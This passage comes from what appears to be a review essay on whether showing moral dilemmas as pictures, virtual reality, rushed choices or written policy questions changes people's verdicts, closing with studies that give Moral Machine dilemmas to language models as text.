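The results gave the prediction little support. People were harsher with video in six of the twelve comparisons and more lenient in the other six. Only one gap was larger than 10 percentage points, the drop from 49.7% to 32.1% in willingness to do the impure act. A simple test on the counts that Grohmann and colleagues report gives a p-value of about 0.005 for that drop, which narrowly misses the strict significance threshold of 0.004 for twelve comparisons.

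Viewers found the act as acceptable as readers did but were less willing to do it themselves. If that drop in willingness is real, a survey that asked only about acceptability would have missed the effect of format. The French study of the footbridge case found a similar split between judgment and willingness to act. The Luxembourg scenes, however, showed ordinary wrongdoing rather than a choice between one life and five.

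### The missing comparison with still pictures

Few studies have compared still pictures with prose for the switch or footbridge case. Awad and colleagues showed pictures and text together, and the experiments with richer formats added movement, sound or a task. The lack of direct comparisons is a serious gap for machine ethics because the best-known survey used still icons.

The virtual-reality results are a poor guide to how icons affect people's verdicts. Someone looking at icons can see the victims, as someone in a headset can, but doesn't stand beside them, hear a voice suggesting what to do or carry out the killing. The tests so far give little reason to think that seeing the victims makes people push, and therefore little reason to expect icons to have the same effect.

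## Why pictures or quick answers might change a verdict

Results from virtual reality may have little bearing on ordinary pictures, but psychologists have other reasons to think that pictures could change verdicts. Pictures might affect what people imagine, how abstractly they think or how quickly they answer. All three ideas suggest that people would be more likely to refuse to sacrifice one person to save several when they see a picture than when they read a text. In the footbridge case, however, virtual reality had the opposite effect.

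Most of the evidence is indirect. The experiments on mental imagery used written dilemmas, the main experiments on abstract thinking didn't involve dilemmas, and most experiments on speed used a single format.

### Picturing the victim

Someone who reads about the footbridge case may picture the man falling and feel that pushing him would be wrong. In *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios*, the Spanish translation of their 2012 article *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, Amit and Greene (2015) argue that such images help trigger the emotional response that dual-process theory links to deontological verdicts. On their account, people picture the man they would push more vividly than the five they would save, so imagery favours refusing to push. They tested this in three experiments.

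In Amit and Greene's first study, 50 people did a matching task with shapes and the same task with words. For example, they saw a triangle with red stripes, or the words for one, and chose which of two other items was more similar. Amit and Greene subtracted each person's accuracy with words from their accuracy with shapes, and treated a higher score as a sign of a more visual thinking style. Participants then read seven dilemmas and rated how acceptable it was to kill one person to save several. More visual thinkers tended to rate the killing as less acceptable (a correlation of −0.37, p = 0.007).

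With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.59 to −0.10, so the relationship could be strong or slight. The score also depends on both tasks, so a person could count as visual by being good with shapes or bad with words. The correlation doesn't show which matters.

The second experiment is better evidence, because Amit and Greene interfered directly with people's imagery. Forty people read dilemmas, and before each verdict they either did a distracting visual or verbal task or just waited. In the visual task, they watched a rapid series of shapes and indicated whether each one matched the shape two places earlier. The verbal task was the same but used the names of the shapes.

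People found the sacrifice more acceptable with the visual task than with the verbal task (p < 0.01) or no task (p = 0.04). The average ratings on a logarithmic scale were 0.55, 0.47 and 0.46, respectively, or about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.9 on the original seven-point scale if the logarithms are base 10. Distraction in general doesn't explain the result, because people found the two tasks about equally difficult and only the visual one had an effect.

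In their third experiment, Amit and Greene studied what people imagine by randomly assigning 370 people to read either the switch case or the footbridge case. The 342 who said they had pictured the events rated whether they had seen the one person or the five more vividly, on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and lower numbers meant they had seen the one more vividly. The average was 2.8 in the footbridge case and 3.8 in the switch case, and the switch average was not significantly different from 4. People who pictured the one person more vividly also gave more deontological verdicts, but the correlation was only 0.18, so vividness accounted for about 3% of the variation in verdicts.

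Amit and Greene conclude that this imbalance partly explains why people object more to pushing the man than to throwing the switch. The data also fit the reverse explanation, in which people decide the push is wrong and then dwell on the man. Half of the participants described their images only after giving a verdict. The rest described them before giving one, but they had already read the dilemma and may have made up their minds.

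### From imagined scenes to printed pictures

None of the three experiments showed anyone a picture of a dilemma. In an interview for KAZU's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment*, Amit suggested that pictures in the news could have a similar effect. An axe attack that kills two people might look worse on television than a drone strike that kills 100, because the camera doesn't show the strike's victims up close. This is plausible, but a picture on a page differs from a mental one because the illustrator decides what to emphasise.

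A drawing showing the man and the five at the same size could remove the imbalance that Amit and Greene found. It could even make people more utilitarian than text does, by clearly showing five people they would otherwise imagine only vaguely. The effect of pictures on refusals should therefore depend on what they show.

Researchers could test this with three drawings of the footbridge case, all with the same caption. One would show the man up close, another would show the five up close, and the third would give both equal space. If Amit and Greene are right, the first drawing should produce the most refusals to push and the second the fewest. If all three produced about the same verdicts in a large study, the imagery account would probably not apply to printed pictures, even if it is correct about people who read the dilemma.

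Most people in the virtual-reality study *Virtual Morality* pushed a man they could see right in front of them, which counts against a simple version of the account. But they could also see the people on the track and had to act, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of imagery.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the interference experiment, but there is newer work on imagery. In *The perspective-simulating mind*, Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer (2026) had 156 people read the switch or footbridge case and describe any images they formed. Overall vividness didn't differ reliably between the two cases. This suggests that the footbridge case doesn't simply produce stronger images, but it doesn't contradict the third experiment, which compared how vividly people saw each party.

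Ernst and colleagues also found that readers who pictured the footbridge scene from outside thought pushing was more acceptable than those who pictured it through their own eyes. Viewpoint made no such difference in the switch case, and it didn't meaningfully affect whether people said they would act. Most drawings of trolley cases show the scene from outside. If that viewpoint causes the higher acceptability, a drawing might lead people to accept the push more often, contrary to the general claim that pictures make people more likely to refuse. Ernst and colleagues caution that people may have reconstructed the viewpoint after reaching a verdict.

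### People who can't form mental images

People with aphantasia, who form few or no visual images, offer a natural test of whether images of the victim cause people to refuse. If they do, readers with aphantasia should accept the footbridge sacrifice more often than other readers. No published study seems to report results for such a group on sacrificial dilemmas. In Amit and Greene's third experiment, 28 people said they hadn't pictured the events. Their answers might have given a hint, but Amit and Greene left them out of the analysis, and the group was too small to show much.

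The closest evidence concerns a different kind of harm. Ji, Radomsky and Andrade (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, asked 32 people with aphantasia and 48 people with normal or strong imagery to write down a wish that a loved one would be in a car accident, and then to imagine the accident. Those with aphantasia reported less anxiety, less guilt and a weaker sense of having done something morally wrong. The two groups gave the accident similar ratings for likelihood and severity, so those with aphantasia didn't just take it less seriously.

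This supports the link between imagery and moral emotion. So does a study described in *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery* (Dolan, 2024), in which people with aphantasia reported less emotional engagement with stories. But neither study shows what would happen in a dilemma with victims on both sides, since someone who feels less about the man on the bridge may also feel less about the five people on the track.

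Even a direct comparison of verdicts from people with and without aphantasia would need careful interpretation. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* reports a brain-imaging study of 14 people with aphantasia and 18 others, which found imagery-related activity in the visual areas of people who experience no image. If that activity can influence emotion without a conscious picture, the two groups might give the same verdicts even though visual processing matters.

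### Words and abstract thinking

According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, people can think about the same event more or less abstractly. Someone at a job interview might think abstractly about the goal ("I'm trying to find a job") or concretely about the means of reaching it ("I'm shaking the interviewer's hand"). In this theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or connected with people unlike themselves.

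Amit and Greene use the theory to explain why pictures and words might lead to different verdicts. The word "chair" covers everything from beanbags to electric chairs, but a picture has to show a particular chair. A picture of someone baking a cake will probably also show the mixer and the oven. Pictures should therefore draw attention to how people do something, and words to why they do it. In the footbridge case, pictures should emphasise the push, and text the five lives it would save.

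Some experimental evidence suggests that words promote abstract thinking. Amit and Greene describe an earlier study by Amit and two colleagues in which people sorted items connected with an event, such as a camping trip, into groups. People who saw the items as words used fewer, more abstract groups than those who saw pictures. The same researchers found that people process pictures better when the subject is close in time, space or social relation, and words better when it is distant.

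In *How Words Transcend and Pictures Immerse*, Rim, Amit and colleagues (2015) also found that people used broader categories for words than for pictures. In another experiment, seeing words led people to focus more on the whole of whatever they saw next, while pictures led them to focus more on its parts. The link also worked in reverse, as people who had been thinking about why someone does something, rather than how, went on to think more in words.

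These experiments are about categories and attention, and the evidence that their results extend to moral verdicts is weak. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, found that concrete thinking made people judge bad behaviour more harshly and good behaviour more favourably. But an earlier study had found stronger judgments about distant behaviour, which people should think about more abstractly. Even if Gong and Medin are right, it isn't clear how concrete thinking would change verdicts on dilemmas, because it might make pushing the man seem worse but saving five people seem better.

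Amit and Greene's second experiment also gives little support to the verbal half of the theory. If thinking in words encourages utilitarian verdicts, a verbal distraction should have led to more deontological ones, but it had no detectable effect. Amit and Greene suggest that verbal thinking may play little part in these dilemmas, or that people notice verbal interference and compensate for it. Either explanation is possible, but the experiment shows only that visual thinking matters.

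### Doubts about the theory behind the abstraction account

A replication project has cast doubt on construal-level theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, randomly assigned 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions to think about events that were near or distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. They then measured whether participants preferred to describe actions by their purpose or by the steps involved.

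The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |

An effect of 0.92 means that if we randomly paired people from the two groups, the person thinking about the distant event would think more abstractly in about 74% of pairs. With an effect of 0.08, the figure would be about 52%, barely above chance. The reversed effect of social distance disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for some answer options sounding more positive than others.

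Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the project had many inattentive participants, non-native speakers of the study's language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations. They also report a new study that found an effect of distance in time. The faults they describe could have hidden a real effect, but they would have had to remove nearly all of it, because the original effect of time was more than ten times as large as the one in the replication.

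The project didn't compare words with pictures, so the medium could affect abstraction even if distance hardly does. Still, the main experiments on words and pictures come from an overlapping group of researchers, and a related finding failed to replicate. *The Use of Visual and Verbal Means of Communication Across Psychological Distance* (Amit, Wakslak and Trope, 2013) found that people were more inclined to send pictures to those close to them and words to those further away. A master's thesis, *Communication beyond Time, Space and Social Distance* (Kleinbrod, 2021), repeated one of the five experiments and found no significant effect. In the thesis's second experiment, people did see the senders of abstract content as more distant, but there was no sign that a change in how abstractly they were thinking explained this.

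Pictures also vary in how abstract they are. Lee, Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that black-and-white images draw attention to an object's essential form and colour images to its details. A Moral Machine icon of an elderly man, like the words "elderly man", stands for elderly men in general, while a photograph shows one man's face and clothes. If abstraction matters, icons should produce verdicts similar to those from text, and colour photographs should lead more people to refuse to push the man. The account would be less plausible if icons and photographs had the same effect, or if verdicts from icons differed more from text verdicts than those from photographs did.

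This prediction also helps distinguish the abstraction account from the imagery account. A detailed photograph that gives equal space to the man and the five should still draw attention to the means, so the abstraction account predicts more refusals than with text. The imagery account doesn't, because the photograph makes neither side more vivid. Amit and Greene weren't trying to distinguish the accounts, and their experiments fit both.

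### Answering quickly

People can take in a picture faster than a paragraph, so they may answer with less thought. According to dual-process theory, less thought should lead to fewer utilitarian verdicts. Researchers have tested this mostly by limiting the time people have to answer.

Results on quick answers conflict. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and Moral Judgment*, found that people who had to answer fast gave more deontological verdicts in dilemmas that involved harming someone up close. But in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, neither time pressure nor a distracting memory task changed verdicts in trolley cases. That study was large, so a lack of participants is unlikely to explain why it found no effect.

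Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, asked people for two answers to the same dilemma. People had to give the first quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then could take as long as they liked over the second. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. A wish to be consistent might explain why they didn't change their minds, but not why their first answer was utilitarian.

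Reaction times are also weaker evidence than they first seemed. Greene has conceded that a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues overturned his team's interpretation of its original reaction-time data, though he still defends dual-process theory. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, found that people who reason better tend to give more utilitarian verdicts. Such people may do so even when they answer quickly.

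### Quick answers to Moral Machine pictures

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of answering speed, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. A self-driving car had to kill either a pedestrian or everyone inside it. Participants had either less than five seconds or up to 30 seconds to answer, with an on-screen timer counting down. They also imagined themselves as the pedestrian, a passenger or an observer.

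The table shows the share who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian in the first four studies, as a simple average of the three viewpoints.

| Study | People in the car | Car's original course | Under 5 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One adult | Towards the pedestrian | 21% | 36% |
| 2 | One adult | Towards a barrier | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | Two adults | Towards a barrier | 20% | 51% |
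| 4 | An adult and a child | Towards a barrier | 27% | 55% |

Hurried people spared the pedestrian more often in every study. They weren't just leaving the car on its course, because sparing the pedestrian meant swerving in the first study and going straight in the others. They weren't answering at random either, because that would have moved their answers towards 50%.

Frank and colleagues describe the hurried answers as deontological. That label doesn't suit the first two studies, in which one person would die either way. It fits the third and fourth better, because the car had to swerve into the pedestrian to save two people. The most informative comparison is between the second and third studies, where adding a second passenger raised the share who would sacrifice the pedestrian by about 19 points among people with more time, but not at all among those in a hurry.

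Some of the hurried participants may not have noticed the second passenger, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that counting lives takes time. They had less than five seconds to compare two pictures with several small figures. If they thought there was one person in the car, their answers would match those in the second study, and they did. Asking people afterwards how many passengers they had seen would show whether this happened. The two studies also recruited their participants separately, so other differences between the samples could have contributed.

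Another problem is that Frank and colleagues excluded people according to how fast they answered. The survey software didn't enforce the time limits, so they removed anyone in the hurried group who took seven seconds or more and anyone in the other group who took less. This removed about a quarter of participants and undid some of the random assignment, since the remaining groups differed in how quickly people naturally answer as well as in their instructions.

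The exclusions could matter, because in two later studies in the same article, which set no time limit, people who took longer were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian. But the exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the time limit made no difference in the first study and the same share of each group was removed, the slow people removed from the hurried group would need to have sacrificed the pedestrian about 46 percentage points more often than the fast people removed from the other group. Under the same assumptions, the difference in the third study would need to be more than 80 points. Analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to would settle whether the exclusions caused the effect.

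All the participants saw pictures, so the studies don't show that people answer pictures differently from text. They do suggest that a picture survey could get different results by encouraging people to hurry. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* found no effect of time pressure with written dilemmas, so hurrying may matter more with pictures. But the dilemmas and samples also differed, so the comparison can't establish this.

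### Listening and reading

Readers can slow down or reread a sentence, but listeners have to keep up with the speaker. Geipel and Keysar (2023), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, gave people the same problems aloud or in writing. Listeners gave more intuitive and less analytic answers than readers. The problems ranged from trivia questions to logical arguments, so the results may not apply to moral dilemmas.

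If they do apply, they add another difference between text and virtual reality, because the headset group in *Virtual Morality* heard instructions that the other group read. But listening probably doesn't explain why more of the headset group pushed the man. If listening encourages intuition, and intuition favours refusing, the headset group should have pushed less often than readers said they would.

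### Separating pictures from speed

Pictures and quick answers often go together, but they don't have to. Someone can study a picture for several minutes or read the label "child" in under a second. A researcher can therefore vary format and time separately, by giving people either a picture or a text with the same facts, and a short or long time to answer.

The table shows invented results for the share of people who would sacrifice one person to save several.

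| What affects verdicts | Text, hurried | Text, unhurried | Picture, hurried | Picture, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the picture | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Only hurry | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Hurry, but only with pictures | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Both, independently | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

In an ordinary survey, people might spend five seconds on a picture and 30 on a text. A researcher who compared verdicts on the two formats would then be comparing the hurried picture group with the unhurried text group. In the first three rows, that comparison gives the same result, 40% against 50%, although the causes differ. Testing all four groups would distinguish these causes, because each row has a different pattern across the four.

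To run the experiment, researchers could start the clock only when the question appeared. Half of the participants would have five seconds to answer, and the other half would have to wait 30 seconds before answering. Afterwards, everyone would say how many people had been in danger on each side, which would show whether any group had missed a victim. The researchers would keep participants in their original groups however quickly they answered.

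The second experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues came close to this design because it combined two formats with two time limits. But none of its dilemmas set one life against several, and Frank and colleagues would have counted even its longer time limit as hurried. Testing the explanations in this section would require still pictures, a full written story and enough time for the unhurried groups to think.

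## Choosing between pictured victims and answering written policy questions

The best-known challenge to the Moral Machine is *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), which used a text-only survey to ask people whom self-driving cars should save. Most chose to treat everyone equally when they had that option. The survey differed from the Moral Machine in several ways besides its lack of pictures, so the format may not explain the conflicting results.

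### Forced choices in writing

Bigman and Gray's main study had 2,352 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. The questions covered all of the Moral Machine's attributes except species, one at a time. The study randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between only two options, such as having a self-driving car kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to have the car treat both groups' lives equally.

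People given two options favoured the same sides as the Moral Machine's respondents. For example, 87.7% would save women and let men die. Bigman and Gray concluded that their simpler method had produced the same results, but the effects match only in direction and differ greatly in size. The 87.7% corresponds to an effect of 0.877 − 0.123, or about 0.75. Paulo and colleagues give the Moral Machine's effect for gender as 0.12, which means that its respondents spared the female characters only about 56% of the time.

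The table gives the same comparison for age and number, using percentages that Paulo and colleagues report from Bigman and Gray's supplement. Each figure for the written questions is the share of people who favoured one side minus the share who favoured the other. People who chose equal treatment count as favouring neither.

| Preference | Moral Machine | Written, two options | Written, "treat equally" offered | Written, equality option reworded |
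|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.02 or less | 0.07 or less |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

For gender, the Moral Machine's forced choices came much closer to the written answers with an equality option than to the written forced choices.

### Why the forced written effects were larger

The most likely reason is that Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time. The Moral Machine varied several attributes at once, so someone with a mild preference for saving women might still spare men who had obeyed the crossing signal. The written question offered nothing else to consider, so even a mild preference would decide the answer.

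Suppose that 87.7% of the Moral Machine's respondents would also have spared women if nothing else had differed, and that other features settled most of the dilemmas, in women's favour half the time. Gender would then need to decide only 16% of the dilemmas (0.12 / 0.75) to produce the published effect. The same calculation gives 53% for age and 51% for number. The same values could therefore produce both sets of results if age and number overrode other considerations far more often than gender did.

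The Moral Machine also let people avoid using gender. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, their response to Bigman and Gray, that someone who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it in every dilemma and decide on some other basis. If millions had done so, the age effect would have vanished. People who answered a written question with two options could not do this.

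Other explanations are weaker. Misread icons could shrink an effect from 0.75 to 0.12 only if about 84% of respondents couldn't tell the men from the women. The Moral Machine's mostly male sample also explains little of the gap. Awad and colleagues found that being male lowered the preference for sparing women by only 0.06, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have raised the overall effect by about 0.01. Nationality doesn't explain the gap either, since none of the 104 countries in their chart has an effect close to 0.75.

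The format may still have contributed. A written question mentions men and women explicitly, while someone looking at icons may not think about gender at all. Randomly assigning people to see Moral Machine dilemmas as icons or as sentences would test this.

### When people could choose equal treatment

With the third option available, 97.9% of people wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and 77.3% wanted the same for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where 60.0% still preferred to save more lives and 39.7% chose equal treatment.

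Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to the two versions and asked both groups the same kind of question, so the extra option almost certainly caused the change. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether equal treatment had been an option. But even if all 647 had seen that option and rejected it, 64% of the people who saw it would still have chosen equal treatment for men and women.

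The 87.7% in the forced choice therefore shows which way people lean when they have to choose, but very few of them wanted cars to act on that preference. Bigman and Gray argue that a survey forcing people to choose between black and white victims might similarly reveal a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want to share the road with racist cars.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions were based only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's were also based on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. This is strong evidence that people oppose using all those personal features together, but weaker evidence about each one. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but not the rich didn't have that option, and might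 have rejected the second car because it used status.

### The wording of the equality option

The equality option in the main study had an advantage because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Awad and colleagues note that it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, 843 Americans could choose to have the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Fewer did so for age (61.1%), and only 17.9% did so for the number of lives at stake. Legality was an exception among the victims' features, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

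Awad and colleagues calculated that the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The version printed in *Nature* has "by 16 percentage points to 27%", apparently by mistake.) They attribute the fall to the wording, but the sample changed too. The main study used samples resembling the American and British populations, while the second study used an American online panel with an average age of 35. Randomly assigning people from one sample to the two wordings would show how much of the fall was due to the wording and how much to the change of sample.

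The fall hardly matters for gender, where almost everyone chose equality with either wording. It matters more for age, because a further drop of about 11 points would remove the majority for equal treatment.

### Sliders with pictures at each end

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from people who could express a preference for equality. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could volunteer to help explain their decisions, and those who did saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider had a picture of a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant treating them equally. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving the team data from 585,531 users.

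The slider settings mostly matched the choices in the dilemmas. Users clearly favoured saving humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who were crossing legally. The dilemmas had shown weak preferences on gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers, and for these the most common slider setting was the middle.

Social status was the exception. Its effect in the dilemmas was 0.35, the same as legality's, but most users chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias against lower-status victims that users wouldn't want cars to act on.

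Like Bigman and Gray's questions, the sliders covered one attribute at a time, in general terms, and allowed people to choose equality, but they used pictures. The results still differed on age, since slider users favoured the young while most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. The pictures may explain this difference, but there are several other possible causes.

The sliders' starting positions may have influenced the answers. The site set each slider to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict those choices. Because some users left a slider where it was, Awad and colleagues also looked only at people who had moved it. For at least one slider, that left 190,862 people, about a third of the total. But this doesn't remove the influence of the starting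 position, because someone who moves a slider slightly from a strong preference still ends up with a strong preference. Starting the sliders at random positions would show how much this mattered.

The result for status is more convincing than the others because of where the sliders started. Any reluctance to move the status slider would have kept users close to the preference they had shown in the dilemmas, yet many moved it to the middle.

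It is also unclear what users thought they were being asked. The reply describes the sliders as showing how important each attribute should be. But in the original article, Awad and colleagues said users could move them to edit a summary of their decisions and report how important each attribute had been. Someone who set the age slider near the baby may have meant "I saved the young" without meaning that cars should do so.

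A slider can record a slight preference for the young, but a person with only three options might choose equal treatment instead. Picturing a baby may also have affected the results, since Bigman and Gray asked about children.

### What "equal" treatment tells a car to do

Suppose a self-driving car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. An instruction to treat them equally doesn't settle what the car should do. It could toss a coin, giving each a 50% chance of survival, or it could always stay on course, which ignores gender but gives the woman no chance.

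Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that impartiality better describes what people want in such cases. They take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration does not influence it, in this case the victims' personal characteristics. Impartiality rules out choosing the man because he is a man, but the car still needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating from one accident to the next.

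The choice of rule can determine how many people die. In one example, a car is about to hit a mother and child. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. Staying on course would be impartial but would kill both. Choosing at random among all three options might also kill both. A better impartial rule would exclude the option with more deaths and then choose at random between the other two.

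Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine written dilemmas to test whether the choice of impartial rule affects their answers. The potential victims were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Participants could save either one or choose an impartial option, which was staying on course, choosing at random or alternating, depending on the version.

| Version | Share choosing the impartial option |
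|---|---|
| All nine dilemmas | 68% |
| Staying on course | 76% |
| Random choice | 67% |
| Alternation | 61% |
| Man and woman | 90% |
| Doctor and homeless person | 74% |
| Child and elderly person | 41% |

The results support the claim that "equal" is too vague, because approval varied by 15 points across three impartial rules. They are less direct evidence that impartiality is what attracts people, since some people who chose to stay on course may simply have preferred the car not to intervene. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, a survey can't test impartiality separately from a decision rule, but majority support for three quite different rules makes it more likely that impartiality is part of the appeal.

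Age shows most clearly that the details matter. Of 102 people, only 41% chose an impartial option, and 59% saved the child. Bigman and Gray's two wordings had produced 77% and 61% support for equality. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people find equality more attractive when nobody spells out what it involves. The samples also differed, and this one was small, but the 95% confidence interval for the 41% extends only to about 51%. Support for cars ignoring age thus varied by up to 36 points across three surveys that were all written.

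Some people accept a random choice even when it could cause more harm. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, ran a laboratory experiment in which students first earned money by doing a tedious task. A student then had to cancel either one other person's earnings or two other people's, or let a computer choose at random. When the decision was hypothetical, 35% of 52 students chose the random draw. When people really lost their money, 46% of 50 did, about as many as the 48% who chose to cancel one person's earnings. The groups are too small to show that real stakes made a difference. The students knew that the draw had an even chance of harming two people instead of one, so many were willing to accept greater expected harm to avoid choosing a victim themselves, though the share might differ with lives at stake.

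### Judging a case and endorsing a rule

The Moral Machine asked what a car should do in the accident shown on the screen, while Bigman and Gray asked how cars should treat whole groups of people. The same person might reasonably answer these two questions differently, and there is good evidence that people do, even when both questions are written.

*Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2020) reports eight experiments with 2,310 people. Most concerned choices such as whether to save a doctor over a long-term unemployed person because the doctor would do more for others. People were more willing to save the doctor in a single emergency than to support a general rule of doing so.

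The gap remained when the rule covered almost nothing beyond the single case. In one experiment, a hospital had one kidney for two patients. The proposed rule applied only to emergencies in which a doctor and an unemployed person had the same medical need and were otherwise similar, and only if there were no other reasons against it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, support averaged 5.10 for the single decision and 3.91 for the rule. In a version with firefighters and a burning building, the averages were 5.08 and 3.68.

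Fear that officials might misuse a rule doesn't seem to fully explain why people support a rule less than a single decision. In another experiment, readers learned that the government would cancel the hospital's rule the next day. Average support for the rule was still lower than for the single decision (4.09 versus 4.97) and about the same as for a lasting rule. People may think it wrong to plan for choosing between lives until they have to, or they may want someone to consider each case on its merits.

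Many people couldn't justify the difference once they noticed it. When people rated only the single decision or only the rule, the average ratings differed by 1.09 points. When they rated both on one page, the gap was 0.24 points, and 75% gave both the same rating. The gap was smaller mostly because support for the single decision was lower.

This could explain the Moral Machine's results for social status. Users often spared the executive over the homeless person when choosing between particular victims in the dilemmas, but mostly preferred equality when the sliders asked about status in general. Caviola and colleagues found a similar shift for a similar attribute without using pictures. The match isn't exact, though, because their doctor had rare skills that would save other lives, while nothing in the Moral Machine suggested that the executive was more useful.

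The same shift appeared in a sacrificial dilemma about an overcrowded lifeboat. Support for throwing one person overboard to save the rest averaged 4.55 when presented as a single decision and 3.69 when presented as the cruise ship's policy. This fits poorly with the idea, discussed by Amit and Greene, that abstract thinking favours utilitarian verdicts, because a policy is more abstract than a single emergency.

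Asking about general rules doesn't explain why Bigman and Gray's forced choices produced such large effects. If people are warier of favouring one group in a rule, the written effects should have been smaller than the Moral Machine's. But participants couldn't express that wariness, because both options favoured a group.

### What the dispute shows about format

Bigman and Gray's clearest finding is that most people chose a third option when it was added to a written question. We expect many people would choose it in a picture survey too, and the slider result for status suggests this, but their experiment didn't test it. The difference between judging a case and endorsing a rule also doesn't depend on format, since Caviola and colleagues found it using text alone.

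People's preferences pointed the same way in the Moral Machine and the written forced choices, despite the change of medium, question and sample. This is weak evidence that the icons didn't reverse those preferences. We can't infer whether the icons strengthened or weakened them, because asking about one attribute at a time could account for the entire difference in strength between the two surveys.

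Format and generality are hard to separate because a picture has to show a particular accident, while a sentence can state a rule. Adding a general question to a picture may not separate them. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, support for a hospital's general rule averaged 3.28 when the emergency was hypothetical and 4.41 when the board proposed the rule during an actual emergency. In a later experiment with narrower rules, the difference was smaller and not significant. A picture might likewise make people more willing to accept a rule by making the emergency seem real.

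A picture of a road also has to show somebody in the car's path. Viewers who don't want to choose by gender can therefore keep the car on course, but readers asked only about "men" and "women" don't have that option.

One experiment could separate these factors. Everyone would consider the same accident, with one man and one woman, shown either as icons or as a sentence that included the car's course. Half of each group would decide what the car should do in that accident, and the other half would choose a rule for all such accidents. Half of each resulting group would have only two options, and the other half could also tell the car to ignore gender and stay on course. With about 3,140 people, the experiment would have 80% power to detect a 10-point difference between icons and text in how much the extra option changed the share who would save the woman.

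## The same dilemmas given to AI models as text and as images

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 5,000 or 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 language-model configurations, which differed in size, version and settings. For each configuration, Takemoto calculated the same nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. The distance between a model and the public was the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so a model that differed from people by 0.1 on every attribute would have a distance of 0.3. Larger models tended to be closer to people, with a distance about 21% smaller for a tenfold increase in size. An earlier study, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), covered only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

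Most of these tests use text. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compares models' answers to 27 trolley cases with more than 100 million human votes. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all judged the written switch case permissible. But the people who used the Moral Machine saw icons, so some of the distance Takemoto measured could come from the format, though the study can't show how much.

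A model's answers to text may also be a poor guide to what it does with images. A driving model receives camera views, not a written description of who is in the road. AutoVLA, one of the driving models in *ReactBench-AD* (2026), takes three views at once. A developer who tested such a model's moral choices only in text would be assuming that it chooses the same way when given images.

### Text, caption and image

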